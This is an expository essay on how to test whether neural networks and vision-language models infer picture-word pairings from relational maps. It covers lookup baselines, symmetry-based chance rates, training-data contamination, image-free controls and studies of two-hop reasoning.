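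They explain the near-zero result by noting that M makes each state very likely to be its own successor. A test image has no position of its own in the table, so the network can't give the expected answer and learns only general transition probabilities. They attribute the high self-transition probability to the matrix multiplication that turns T into M. The algebra supports their explanation of the result but suggests a different cause for that probability, because multiplication leaves this T unchanged. The extra weight comes from the identity matrix I. With 100 images of each digit, γ = 0.9 and rows scaled to add up to one, an image's own entry is 0.109 and each of the other 99 is 0.009. If accuracy has its usual meaning, that the largest output must be in the same position as the largest target value, the network has to pick out one particular training image, and for a new image no choice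 is really correct.

The network can recognise new digits and still get the near-zero score, because it can give too much weight to the wrong 3 while putting most of its weight on 3s. The recovered word depends only on the total weight on each digit, so the 93% essentially measures how often the network recognises the digit in the picture.

The improvement with more images fits this interpretation. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 images added variety in the handwriting but did not change the ten words, the ten digits or the relations in M.

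In the other direction, Stoewer and colleagues gave the network word embeddings with random noise added. They judged by eye that all ten digits were clearly recognisable in the recovered images, but did not compute a score. This result doesn't require a map either. The word for 3 is paired with many training images, each with a different target row, so the network does best by spreading its weight evenly over them. The recovered picture should then be roughly the average of all the stored 3s.

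The test used new images, but the network had already learned which word went with each digit. About a third of the training inputs contained both an image and its word. When one was missing, the target still came from the digit label, so a picture of a 3 and the word for 3 had to produce large weights on the same stored examples. At test, the memory matrix supplied the pairing again, because it stores every training image with its word. On the railway, the equivalent would be to teach a model that the kettle goes with *tovi* and then test it on a new drawing of a kettle.

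### What lookup scores on the same digits

If the score measures digit recognition, a system without a map should be able to match it. The usual comparison is a nearest-neighbour baseline, which finds the most similar stored training example and answers with its label, here a word. Each digit has exactly one word, so the baseline gets the word right whenever it gets the digit right, and researchers have often measured its accuracy on these digits.

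Whitelam (2018), in *Simple coarse graining and sampling strategies for image recognition*, compared the images pixel by pixel. Lookup recognised 90% of the 10,000 test images with 900 training images, and 97.2% with all 60,000. The error fell roughly as a power of the number of training images, and interpolating between the two results on that basis gives about 95% for 10,000 training images.

| Training images | Stoewer and colleagues' network | Nearest neighbour on raw pixels (Whitelam) |
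|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 | 75% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 93% | about 95% (interpolated) |
| 60,000 | – | 97.2% |

Lookup scores even higher with a better measure of similarity. In *K-Nearest Neighbour and Support Vector Machine Hybrid Classification* (2020), a version that compared edge directions and considered the three nearest images scored 96.4% with 6,000 training images, though it was tested on only 1,000. *An Improved Nearest Neighbour Classifier* (2022) reports 99.5% for a refined method whose training set also included shifted and rotated copies of the images.

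Ordinary networks don't need a map for this either. In exploratory notes on small training sets, Michael Nielsen describes a simple image network that recognised 86.5% of new digits after training on only 100, ten of each. Adding copies shifted by one pixel raised the score to 92%. A nearest-neighbour system with the same 100 digits scored 70%.

These comparisons are not exact. Stoewer and colleagues used slightly smaller images, and their network had to learn thousands of outputs while coping with missing inputs, which is harder than choosing among ten digits. The difference of two points at 10,000 images may mean nothing. The comparison also does not prove that the network works by finding the nearest image, since it learned its own features for recognising digits. But pure lookup can reach 93%, so the score is no reason to think that the network inferred anything from relations between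 digits.

Much of what Stoewer and colleagues claim is still true. The same network could work with a picture, a word or both, and could fill in whichever was missing. It coped with unfamiliar handwriting and noisy embeddings. Because the memory is a separate table, they can control what experience the system draws on, which they consider a key strength. They say the network learns the similarities between new inputs and the training data, which is true if "similar" means showing the same digit. They acknowledge that digits are a narrow domain. There is less support for their suggestion that such maps could give language models a better sense of context and help them connect abstract concepts to the real world. Their example of context is a lion, which is dangerous in the jungle but safe to look at in a zoo. A map that captured this would have to relate lions to jungles and zoos, but the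 digit map relates each digit only to itself.

### Animals that resemble one another

An earlier map from the same group did contain relations between different items. In Stoewer, Schilling and colleagues (2023), *Neural network based formation of cognitive maps of semantic spaces*, the items were 32 animal species, described by height, weight, number of legs, danger, way of reproducing, and whether they have fur and lungs. The group based the transition probability between two species on one divided by the distance between their lists of features:

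T(s, s′) = 1 / ‖m(s) − m(s′)‖,

where m(s) is the list for species s. Similar animals are therefore more likely to follow each other. The beaver and the sheep, for example, differ only by five kilograms in the group's table, so they are close neighbours, while the elephant and the ant are far apart. Exchanging the labels of the elephant and the ant would change the map.

In the animal map, the species stayed separate with γ = 0.3, with similar ones closer together. With γ = 1 and ten steps, they merged into clusters that matched mammals, insects and amphibians. Stoewer and colleagues measured the clustering on a scale where 0 means complete overlap and −1 means very strong separation. The animal maps went from −0.32, which they called relatively low clustering, to −0.40. The digit predictions scored only about −0.12, although they described that as strong clustering.

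The group also tested the network on six species it had not seen in training. They hid some of the features and filled them in by the same multiplication with stored data. Even with nothing hidden, the recovered values were off by around 5% to 25% of the largest possible distance for each feature. The "up to 95%" accuracy in the abstract corresponds to the lowest error in that range, 5%. With six of the seven features hidden, the error rose to as much as 40%.

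One of the six was the jaguar, with danger, fur and lungs hidden. The network got fur and lungs right at every γ, but estimated danger well only at γ = 0.3. On the four remaining features, the closest species in the training table is the goat, which is as tall as the jaguar and 10 kilograms lighter. A lookup that copied the goat would also get fur and lungs right, but it would give a danger rating of 5 when the jaguar's is 90. The network did better than that at γ = 0.3, so it was not simply copying the nearest animal. It may have combined information from several species, but one feature of one animal is weak evidence, and the group did not run a nearest-neighbour baseline on all six.

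All seven features came from the same hand-made table, so this was not cross-modal inference. The network also did not have to learn how the species were related, because the group calculated T from complete feature lists. But the map has the kind of structure a cross-modal test could use.

### Turning the digits into a test of inference

The digit experiment would need a relation between digits that the network can learn separately from pictures and from words, such as numerical order. As on the railway, the network could receive separate walks through the pictures and the words, in which each digit is one higher or one lower than the last. T would then link 3 to 2 and 4, and T² would link it to 1 and 5, so M would reflect distance along the number line. The line's only symmetry is reversal, which exchanges 0 with 9, 1 with 8, and so on. A single taught pairing would settle the direction,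 since none of the ten digits is in the middle.

The words would have to be invented. spaCy's embeddings come from ordinary text, so they may already reflect the order of the numbers.

The tester would also have to keep the withheld pairings out of every part of the system. Even if pictures of a 7 were never shown together with its word, the network would still be given the pairing if the two shared a target row or if the memory matrix stored them together. Pictures and words would need separate transition tables and separate memories, connected only by the taught pairings.

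Suppose the tester withheld the words for 7 and 8. With the original map of ten islands, the network could at best guess which word belonged to which digit, but with the number line it could work out both. A nearest-neighbour system would get both wrong, as lookup did on the railway. Unfamiliar handwriting would still cause some errors, so the tester should measure digit recognition separately. A network that recognises only 93% of the 7s can't be expected to infer the right word for more than about 93% of them, however good its map is.

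## What has to be withheld, and how guessing is ruled out

The digit network had already learned a word for every digit, so its test pictures were new only in their handwriting. Researchers often call such pictures "unseen", but they also use the word for much harder tests, so success on an "unseen" test can mean different things.

### Four things "unseen" can mean

| What is new at test | On the railway | What success shows |
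|---|---|---|
| Only the example | A new drawing of the kettle, after training on other kettles with *tovi* | The model recognises kettles; lookup is enough |
| The pairing, though a third item connects its two halves | The clock goes with a whistle and the whistle with *yorp*, but the clock and *yorp* never appear together | The model can combine two taught links, or linked their ends in advance |
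| The pairing, with only position to go on | The word for the clock has to come from the clock's place on the line | The model matched the relations between pictures to the relations between words |
| The whole map | Seven new pictures and seven new words on a railway of the same shape | The model learned the shape separately from its contents, if it masters the new railway faster than one of an unfamiliar shape |

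The easiest test uses new examples of pairings the model has already learned. Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, invented 100 people and trained a model to name them from pictures. One of their tests used another picture of each person, so the model had to recognise the person but had already learned the name. Sensory preconditioning is a harder test because it withholds the pairing itself, but a model can still pass it with a few linked associations.

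If no other information links a picture to its word, the two can be matched only by their positions in the two maps. Aho, Roads and Love (2022), in *System alignment supports cross-domain learning and zero-shot generalisation*, tested whether people can use this kind of information. They taught 443 people which houses on a map belonged to six cartoon monsters, which differed in colour and eye angle. For 222 people, these two features corresponded to the coordinates of the monster's house. The others learned randomly assigned houses, and took five rounds to reach the accuracy that the first group had in round two. Everyone then saw a new monster and two new houses. In the first group, 59.0% chose the right house, compared with the 50% expected from guessing (p = 0.007).

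That effect is small, and it may not all come from matching the two maps. Depending on where the new houses stood, people could also have picked the house closer to the home of the most similar monster. This strategy doesn't work on the railway, because a station's appearance is unrelated to its position.

If the map is wholly new, the tester has to check whether the model learns a familiar shape faster than an unfamiliar one, because a capable model could build the new map from scratch given enough walks. The railway is a poor choice for this test because it has no loops, so a walk that reaches every station has to cross every link and leaves none to infer. The learner described by Whittington and colleagues could infer links it had never travelled only because its map had many loops.

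### Elimination

*Signatures of cross-modal alignment in children's early concepts* gives an everyday example of inference from position. A child hears a documentary describe okapis in much the same way as zebras. At the zoo, she sees an unknown animal that looks a bit like a zebra and a bit like a giraffe, and concludes that it is an okapi. But she already knows the names of the zebra and the giraffe, so if "okapi" is the only animal name left over, she could reach the same answer without comparing anything.

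The same thing happens on the railway if the tester teaches six pairings and withholds only the one between the clock and *yorp*. Only one picture and one word are left unpaired, so a model can match them by elimination and score 100% on withheld pairings without any map.

Children use elimination when they learn words. They tend to assume that a new word belongs to an unfamiliar object, which psychologists call the mutual exclusivity bias. Thai, Stojanov and colleagues (2025), in *MEBench*, found only a weak bias in the vision-language models they tested, but *Visually Grounded Speech Models have a Mutual Exclusivity Bias* (2024) reports a strong and consistent one in a model trained on spoken words and images. Testers can't know in advance whether a particular model uses elimination, so they should compute the baseline as if it does.

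If the tester withholds k pairings, a model that avoids the taught words and guesses among the rest has a 1/k chance of being right on each picture, so it gets one right on average, whatever k is. Its expected accuracy is 50% with two withheld pairings, 33% with three and 17% with six, which is a good reason to withhold as many as possible.

The procedure can bring elimination back in. Suppose the tester withholds six pairings but reveals the right word after each answer. The model then guesses among six words, then five, then four, and the expected number of correct answers is

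1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1 = 2.45,

or 41%. Multiple-choice questions can be worse. If the options for the clock are *yorp* and three taught words, elimination gives the answer immediately. So the options should all be withheld words, and the model should get no feedback. Aho and colleagues followed the first of these rules when they offered two new houses and none of the occupied ones.

### How many pairings the map can recover

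The more pairings the tester withholds, the more the model has to infer from the structure, and some structures don't contain enough information. Suppose the tester teaches only the pairing of the kettle with *tovi*, and the model has perfect maps of the pictures and the words. Its score on the other six pairings still depends on the symmetries of the map.

If the seven items have no relations, any of the six remaining words could belong to any of the six remaining pictures, and expected accuracy is 1/6. If the stations form a ring, the taught pairing fixes one point, but the ring can still be flipped around that point. The picture one stop clockwise from the kettle might go with the word one stop clockwise from *tovi* or one stop anticlockwise. The pictures two and three stops away are ambiguous in the same way, so each remaining picture has two possible words and expected accuracy is 1/2.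 On the branched railway, no two stations can change places without breaking a link, so expected accuracy is 1.

The general rule follows from the same reasoning. Take every relabelling that preserves all the relations and leaves the taught items where they are. Put two withheld items in the same group if one of these relabellings moves one to the other's place. Nothing in the map distinguishes the members of a group, so in a group of g items each has a 1/g chance of getting the right word. The whole group contributes g × 1/g = 1 correct answer on average, and therefore

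expected accuracy = number of groups / number of withheld items.

The rule assumes that the tester assigned the words at random, so that no member of a group is a better guess than another.

| Map of seven stations | Symmetries | Groups once the kettle is taught | Expected accuracy | Fewest pairings that settle every word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relations | 5,040 | 1 | 1/6 | 6 |
| Junction with three branches of two | 6 | 2 | 1/3 | 2 |
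| Ring | 14 | 3 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Junction with branches of one, two and three | 1 (no change) | 6 | 1 | 0 |

(If a map has a junction, the kettle is there.) The last column gives what mathematicians call the determining number. *Hypergraphs for computing determining sets of Kneser graphs* (2011) gives its value for several standard shapes, including a line (one), a ring (two), and a map where every item is linked to every other (all but one of the items). Fixing all but one item is enough on any map, because the last item can again be placed by elimination.

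The branched railway is the smallest branching map without loops that has no symmetries. A large railway without loops, drawn at random, will almost certainly have two dead ends attached to the same station, which can be swapped without changing the map. If loops are allowed, almost all large random networks have no symmetry. In either case, the tester should count the map's symmetries before training anything.

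On a symmetric map such as a ring, a model that lines up the two rings as wholes will get all six words right or all six wrong, depending on which way round it puts them. A model that chooses separately within each of the three pairs of words will do that only a quarter of the time. So an average of 50% on a ring is evidence for a map if it comes from perfect and zero scores, but not if it comes from mixed scores.

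The calculated accuracy is also the highest average accuracy a model can reach from structure alone. If the items have no relations and the model still averages well over 1/6 across many runs, it is using information other than the map. This is one reason for the shuffled-map control, which keeps the items and pairings but scrambles the relations.

### What a public model has already seen

These calculations assume that the tester controls the training. Nobody can withhold a pairing from a model that has already trained on much of the web. Researchers call performance "zero-shot" when a model does a task without any training examples for it, as when CLIP sorts photographs into categories it was never specifically trained to use. But CLIP's training captions may have mentioned those categories thousands of times.

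*Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) counts how often the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection, appear in the captions of LAION-400M, a set of 400 million image-text pairs. Each tenfold increase in mentions added roughly the same number of percentage points to zero-shot accuracy, though some common categories did badly. The higher frequency seems to cause the higher accuracy, since a model that saw rare concepts more often during training beat a comparison model on those concepts after seeing half as many samples in total.

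The evidence for commercial models is less direct because their training data is secret. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL recognised emotions better when the words for them were more common in ordinary text. The test set contained equal numbers of each emotion.

Pairs of concepts matter too. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured how often two words appear in the same caption, compared with what their separate frequencies would predict:

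PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ].

This quantity, pointwise mutual information (PMI), is zero if the words occur together as often as expected by chance, and positive if they occur together more often. Qu and Xie generated 200,000 pictures, each showing an ImageNet object with another object, and asked a CLIP model to identify the ImageNet object. Accuracy correlated closely with the pair's PMI (r = 0.97), and was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of pictures with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. Larger models barely narrowed the gap. Pasting a small picture of an object not usually found with the first into an ordinary photograph also lowered accuracy, by up to 10 points. The correlation also appeared in LLaVA, a vision-language model built on CLIP (r = 0.70 and 0.62 on two sets of questions).

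Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, seem to have found the opposite. They searched the training data of several CLIP models and kept only test examples whose combination of objects never appeared there. The models matched these pictures and captions nearly as well as ones with familiar combinations, and their performance could be predicted from how often the individual objects appeared in the training data.

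The two results are compatible. Wiedemer and colleagues counted a picture of three objects as new if no training example contained all three, even if every pair of them had appeared together. They also counted an answer as correct if the right item was among the top ten, a more lenient test than identifying one object exactly. CLIP can evidently combine objects in new ways, but it is somewhat less accurate on unusual pairs of objects. Neither study withheld an image-word pairing in the sense needed here, because the models had learned a word for every object.

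Models also memorise individual captions. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) describes a test for this called déjà vu. The researchers take a caption from the tested model's training set, find the images from a separate public collection that are closest to it in the model's embedding space, and note which objects those images contain. They repeat this with a reference model that was not trained on the original picture and caption. If the tested model recovers more of the objects in the original picture, it has memorised them. CLIP models memorised even objects that the caption didn't mention.

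Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, used the same kind of comparison to score each picture-caption pair:

alignment = similarity of picture and caption − average similarity of the picture to unrelated captions − average similarity of the caption to unrelated pictures

memorisation = alignment in a model trained with the pair − alignment in a model trained without it

The second model's alignment has to be subtracted because any decent model will closely align a plain photograph of a dog with the caption "dog". To see what gets memorised most, they mixed 500 wrongly captioned pictures with 4,500 correctly captioned ones. The average score was 0.59 for the wrong captions and 0.44 for the correct ones. Wang, Boenisch and colleagues (2026), in *MultiMem*, extended the measure to models that also take audio and video, and again found the most memorisation where the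 parts of an example had little to do with each other. A clock labelled *yorp* is such an example, so the model is likely to store the taught pairings as isolated facts, and a high score on them means even less than it might seem.

One option for a tester who wants to use a public model is to search its training data, as Wiedemer and colleagues did. This requires the data to be public, and the search can miss things. Theirs registered an object only if the caption mentioned it and an image-recognition program also found it, so it could overlook objects in the background, which the déjà vu results show a model can also remember.

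The other option, and the only one for most commercial models, is to invent the items. The tester should make new items for each test, because published ones end up in later training data. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that just mentioning a public test set by name raised models' scores on it considerably.

### Clues in invented items

The sound of an invented word can also hint at its meaning. People reliably match "bouba" with round shapes and "kiki" with jagged ones, and models might do something similar. Words invented to sound round usually contain m, n or l, while those invented to sound jagged usually contain t, k or p. The railway example has this flaw because *murel* sounds round and is the right word for the shell. A model could get that pairing right from sound alone, without any map.

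The evidence that models have such preferences is mixed. Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef (2025), in *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models*, tested two versions of CLIP on pairs of shapes that differed only in whether they were curved or jagged. Both versions matched ordinary English adjectives to the shapes well, but neither consistently matched the invented words. An earlier study found strong sound-shape associations in CLIP, though a replication in Japanese did not. *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?* (2025) reports that newer multimodal language models link invented words to meanings such as "sharp".

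Names can reveal more than sounds do. Wen and colleagues chose each invented person's name to fit the person's gender and one of eight demographic identities, which makes 16 combinations. If a name fully revealed the combination, a model that knew the 100 names could use the picture to narrow down the candidates. By the same arithmetic as for symmetries, it would then get one answer right per combination on average, scoring 16% instead of 1% without having learned who anyone was. Each person also has a random three-digit favourite number, which gives no clue to the face.

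Visual similarity creates the same problem if it correlates with position on the map. Suppose all the stations on the longest branch had blue pictures and words ending in the same letter. A model could then match the branch's pictures to its words as a group without learning a single link.

To control for all of these, the tester can reassign the words to the pictures at random and repeat the experiment with a fresh copy of the model. With seven words, the tester can rotate them so that each picture gets each word in exactly one of seven runs. A model that always answers *murel* to the shell will then be right in one run out of seven, which is no better than chance. The pictures also need to change stations between runs, so that pictures that look alike don't always fall on the same branch. A preference averages out only across runs, so the tester has to report the average. In any single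 run, one lucky match among six withheld pairings still adds 17 percentage points to the score.

Frequency needs a separate control because how often a picture or word appears depends on its station. If each step of a walk goes to a random neighbour, the walk visits each station in proportion to its number of links. The junction takes up 25% of the walk, the stations with two links 17% each and the dead ends 8% each. Common pictures therefore go with common words, however the tester assigns them. With the kettle taught, a model that only counts appearances can sort the other six pictures and words into two groups of three. Guessing within each group gives an expected accuracy of 2/6, or 33%, twice the rate for guessing among all six. The tester can prevent this by showing single items outside the walks until every picture and word has appeared equally often.

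### Answering without the picture

Models can answer some questions about pictures without seeing them. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five models the text of 23,250 questions from 18 widely used benchmarks, without the images, and let each model try every question eight times. The models answered 51.2% correctly on MMMU, a test of university-level knowledge, and 66.7% on AI2D, a test about diagrams. Yuan and colleagues discarded every question that the models answered correctly more than half the time on average, or more than 80% of the time for yes/no questions, which removed 40.7% of the total.

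Asadi and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025 on six benchmarks. Without images, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average. They often described the missing picture in detail, as if they could see it. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions about a set of chest X-rays, without the X-rays themselves. On new questions it outperformed the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It must have relied on regularities in how the questions and answers had been written.

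A model's score without the image can depend on how the tester removes it. Benchmark developers often tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 scored lower under that instruction than when Asadi and colleagues left the image out without comment, so the usual control can underestimate how well a model can do from the text alone. For models that can't run without an image, *HumanVQA* (2026) uses a plain grey one.

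Filtering out such questions can also go too far. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models answered correctly without the image. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, this left only 23% of the questions. Each question has five options, so if three models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions. On the questions that remained, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, below the 20% expected from guessing. This is probably a side effect of the filter, which keeps the questions where the models' guesses from the text are wrong. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) likewise reports that, for 46.1% of 4,751 questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. On a yes/no question, at least one of five independent guessers would be right 97% of the time. Averaging over repeated attempts, as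 Yuan and colleagues did, is less sensitive to luck.

Another way to control for what the text gives away is to keep the questions and adjust the null distribution. *HumanVQA* compares models' right and wrong answers with those of people under four viewing conditions. Without the image, the models' accuracy fell from 57–94% to 49–60%. To test whether the text could explain a model's resemblance to people, the researchers shuffled each model's results only among questions that were equally hard for people and had the same outcome when the model answered without the image. Resemblance beyond the range of the shuffled scores can't come from difficulty or from what the text gives away, because the shuffling preserves both.

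The answer format can also help a model guess correctly. Qu and Xie found that LLaVA tended to answer "yes" when a question mentioned concepts that often occur together, whether or not "yes" was correct. If the railway test uses questions such as "Is this a *yorp*?", the tester should ask about wrong words as well as right ones and compare how often the model says yes to each. In multiple-choice tests, a model may favour an option because of its wording or its place in the list. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark, controls for this by giving models the image and the options without the question. The railway question never changes, so removing it would reveal little, and shuffling the answer options on every trial works better.

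An advantage of the railway test is that, without the pictures, the questions about the six withheld pairings are all identical. A model that always gives the same withheld word gets exactly one right, so the image-free score should average no more than 1/6. If it is reliably higher, the model is getting the answers from another source, such as the file names or the order of the questions.

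## Teaching two links and testing the third

Wen and colleagues came close to running sensory preconditioning on a vision-language model. They taught Gemma-3-4b, a small open model from Google, to name 100 invented people from photographs and to give each person's favourite number from the name. Then they showed it a new photograph and asked for the person's favourite number. No training example had connected a photograph with a number. The model got 65% of the numbers right, although it had learned both links almost perfectly. When the names and the test cues came from written descriptions instead of photographs, it got 11% right.

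### From pictures to words and back

In a simpler first experiment, an image generator made about 100 photographs of each person, and a language model wrote about 100 descriptions in the tone of someone describing a friend. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on either the photographs or the descriptions, with the person's name as the answer. They kept one photograph and one description of each person for testing.

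A model taught from photographs named everyone correctly from new photographs, and 62–68% of people from descriptions. A model taught from descriptions named everyone correctly from new descriptions, but only 35–36% of people from photographs. Both kinds of transfer are well above guessing, even allowing for the hints that names give about gender and ethnicity. Neither requires a map, because the model had already learned to match words such as "glasses", "pink shirt" and "mountains" to pictures that show them.

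Wen and colleagues plotted accuracy in the untaught modality against accuracy in the taught one to see how much of the learning carried over. Repeating a single photograph of each person made the model overfit after about 25 passes, and using a new photograph on every pass prevented this. The 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of the model were more accurate in both modalities than the 4-billion-parameter version. But neither new photographs nor larger models made the plotted line noticeably steeper, and neither did prompting the model to recall what it had learned in the other modality. Practice at captioning pictures of invented people helped, but practice on ordinary captioned photographs did not. Captions of invented people also pair images with words, so a tester who adds them must leave out the withheld items.

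Accuracy in the untaught modality also kept rising after the taught task was nearly perfect, especially for transfer from pictures to text. A tester who stopped training at that point would underestimate it.

The direction of the asymmetry may depend on the material. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), which tested knowledge of everyday culture, found the opposite asymmetry. Training on text questions consistently improved answers to picture questions, while training on picture questions improved text answers by a more modest 1 to 9 percentage points. The models probably knew many of the facts beforehand, so some of the gain may have come from practice with the questions.

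Larger and newer models have gaps too. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, separately, to describe them. The drawings failed about 6% of the checks and the descriptions 45%. In *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) taught three models invented facts that appeared only in the pictures the models learned to draw. One of them, SenseNova-U1, drew the right number on a person's jersey 88% of the time but got none right when asked for the same numbers in text.

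The failure can also occur without fine-tuning. Han, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, trained models from scratch and removed one concept, such as yellow, from either the drawing examples or the question-answering examples. Colours and shapes did not transfer in either direction. Spatial relations, sizes and counts transferred from answering to drawing, but hardly at all from drawing to answering. Yet models that had drawn a colour or shape later learned to answer questions about it faster than models that had never encountered it, so drawing had taught them something useful that the original test did not detect.

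### What chaining predicts

If the model reaches the number by first recalling the name, it needs both steps to succeed. Multiplying the two direct accuracies therefore gives a benchmark:

predicted accuracy = accuracy from cue to name × accuracy from name to number.

| Names taught from | Cue at test | Cue to name | Name to number | Predicted | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Photograph | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
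| Photographs | Description | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Descriptions | Description | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Descriptions | Photograph | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

The model fell well short of the benchmark in all four cases. The 65% comes from only 100 people, but its standard error of about five points is far too small to explain the difference.

The benchmark distinguishes errors caused by a missing link from errors caused by a failure to combine links. When the cue was a description, the model taught from photographs got 73 of the 100 numbers wrong. Even if it had combined the links perfectly, it would have got about 37 wrong, mostly because it could not name the person. The other 36 or so errors came from failing to combine links it had learned.

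Multiplying the two accuracies assumes that errors on the two links are independent, but this hardly matters here. If the model gets a share p of the names right and a share q of the numbers right, it gets both right for a share of people between p + q − 1 and the smaller of p and q. For 0.64 and 0.99, that share is between 0.63 and 0.64. If both accuracies were 0.60, it could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.60, and the product, 0.36, might be badly wrong. In that case, the tester should find the people for whom both links work and report how many of their numbers the model infers.

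In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues scored text questions in a similar way, leaving out those whose starting item and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models combined the facts 80% of the time when the middle item was a country, but only 5% when it was a year.

The benchmark also assumes that a model can use a name it recalls as well as one printed in the question. The test is meant to measure this ability, so the product is the score of a model that has it, not a forecast for any particular model.

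Finally, it assumes that the model can reach the number only through the name. A score above the benchmark would suggest another route, such as a leaked pairing. A model could also get up to 16% right by using a photograph only to narrow down the names by gender and ethnicity, then giving the number of one of the remaining people. The scores of 11% and 5% therefore do not necessarily mean that the model ever identified an individual and followed the link to that person's number.

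In the same experiment, Wen and colleagues taught the model both names and numbers from photographs, and it then gave the right number for 50% of descriptions. When it had to go through the name, it was right for 27%, so the extra link lowered accuracy even though the model had learned it. When they taught names and numbers from photographs or descriptions and then asked for the number with only the name as the cue, accuracy was between 5% and 8%. The model would have had to go from the name back to the person's appearance, the reverse of what it had practised.

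Wen and colleagues conclude that learning from images supports chaining better, but do not explain why. A weaker link from descriptions to names can't be the reason, because each model named everyone correctly when given the kind of cue it was trained on.

### One stored fact or two

Making a model forget a name is another way to test whether photographs and descriptions lead to the same stored fact. Wen and colleagues continued training with a different name for every person and measured how far accuracy on the original names fell. If both modalities led to the same fact, teaching the new names through either one should make the model forget the old names in both.

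That happened only when the relabelling used the modality in which the model had learned the names. When the model had learned the names from photographs and was relabelled through descriptions, it lost accuracy mainly on descriptions and kept most of the original names for photographs. When it had learned them from descriptions and was relabelled through photographs, it lost more accuracy on photographs than on descriptions.

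One explanation is that the model links the name to the kind of cue it was trained on, and a cue in the other modality reaches the name through that link. Changing the original link would then affect both modalities. Training with a cue in the other modality could give that cue its own link to the new name and leave the original link unchanged. The experiment can't settle this, because teaching a new name may hide the old one without erasing it.

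### The same gap in text

Language models have trouble combining links even when no pictures are involved. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The training also included 450 worked examples of two-link questions about other people, which trained the models to give the right kind of answer.

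The models recalled the separate facts perfectly but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. For two models, Balesni and colleagues could also measure the probability assigned to each answer. Both models gave the correct cities about the same probability as cities taken at random from other questions, so they did not favour the right answer even slightly.

The models still failed when Balesni and colleagues forced them to store the facts in the order needed to combine them. Order could matter because these models process their input through a fixed sequence of layers, so a model can look up Hay's birthplace after finding Hay only if it stores the birthplace in a later layer than the marriage. Random placement would put about half of the pairs in the right order, which would still allow about 50% accuracy.

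They suspect that the middle item has the wrong form. Training on the marriage teaches the model to output "Hay", while training on the birthplace teaches it to respond to "Hay" as an input. The two internal representations may not match. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes studies in which models retrieved the right middle item but often did not use it in later layers.

Zhang and Chen (2026) provide more direct support in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*. They built small networks that run the same layers twice and pass the middle item to the second run as an ordinary input word. When they trained these networks only on the answers, two of the three versions solved two-link questions almost perfectly, even though the middle items had never appeared in a two-link training example. Standard networks answered almost none. When Zhang and Chen trained the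 new networks to predict every word, as language models normally do, accuracy rose and then declined. Gemma's 11% score from descriptions fits this explanation, but its 65% from photographs is much harder to reconcile with it.

Models do better if they learned one of the facts in their original training. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught a model the favourite programming languages of invented people, then asked who created each person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, but answered only roughly 20% of the two-link questions. If it always combined the facts it recalled, it would answer about 64%, the product of the two recall rates. This estimate is rough because each rate is an average over many kinds of question.

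Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, found a similar success across modalities. They connected an image encoder to a language model and trained only the connection, without pairing any picture with a category word such as "bird". The system could still apply category words to pictures using what the language model already knew, apparently by going from the picture to a specific word and from there to the category. But when they scrambled which pictures went with which labels, the system succeeded only if the pictures in each category looked alike. If it relied only on the chain through the specific word, this visual similarity should not matter, unless the scrambling also made the labels harder to learn.

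### In the prompt or in the weights

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. A model can also learn facts from its prompt without changing its weights, and it can often combine those facts more freely than facts it learned through fine-tuning.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two methods on reversals. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on sentences that gave an invented celebrity's name followed by a description, such as the title of a film the person had directed. They then gave the model the description and tested whether it chose the right name over three wrong ones. Accuracy was near zero, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the model always chose names that had appeared as answers in training. When the whole training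 set was placed in the prompt instead, accuracy was nearly perfect.

In *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues argue that training on one question stores a fact in a form that suits that question but often not others. They trained networks on thousands of codebooks, each a table for translating symbols into code. Some entries appeared in the tables but never in the examples of encoded messages. The networks could recite those entries. They could also encode messages with them when the table was in the prompt, but almost always failed without it.

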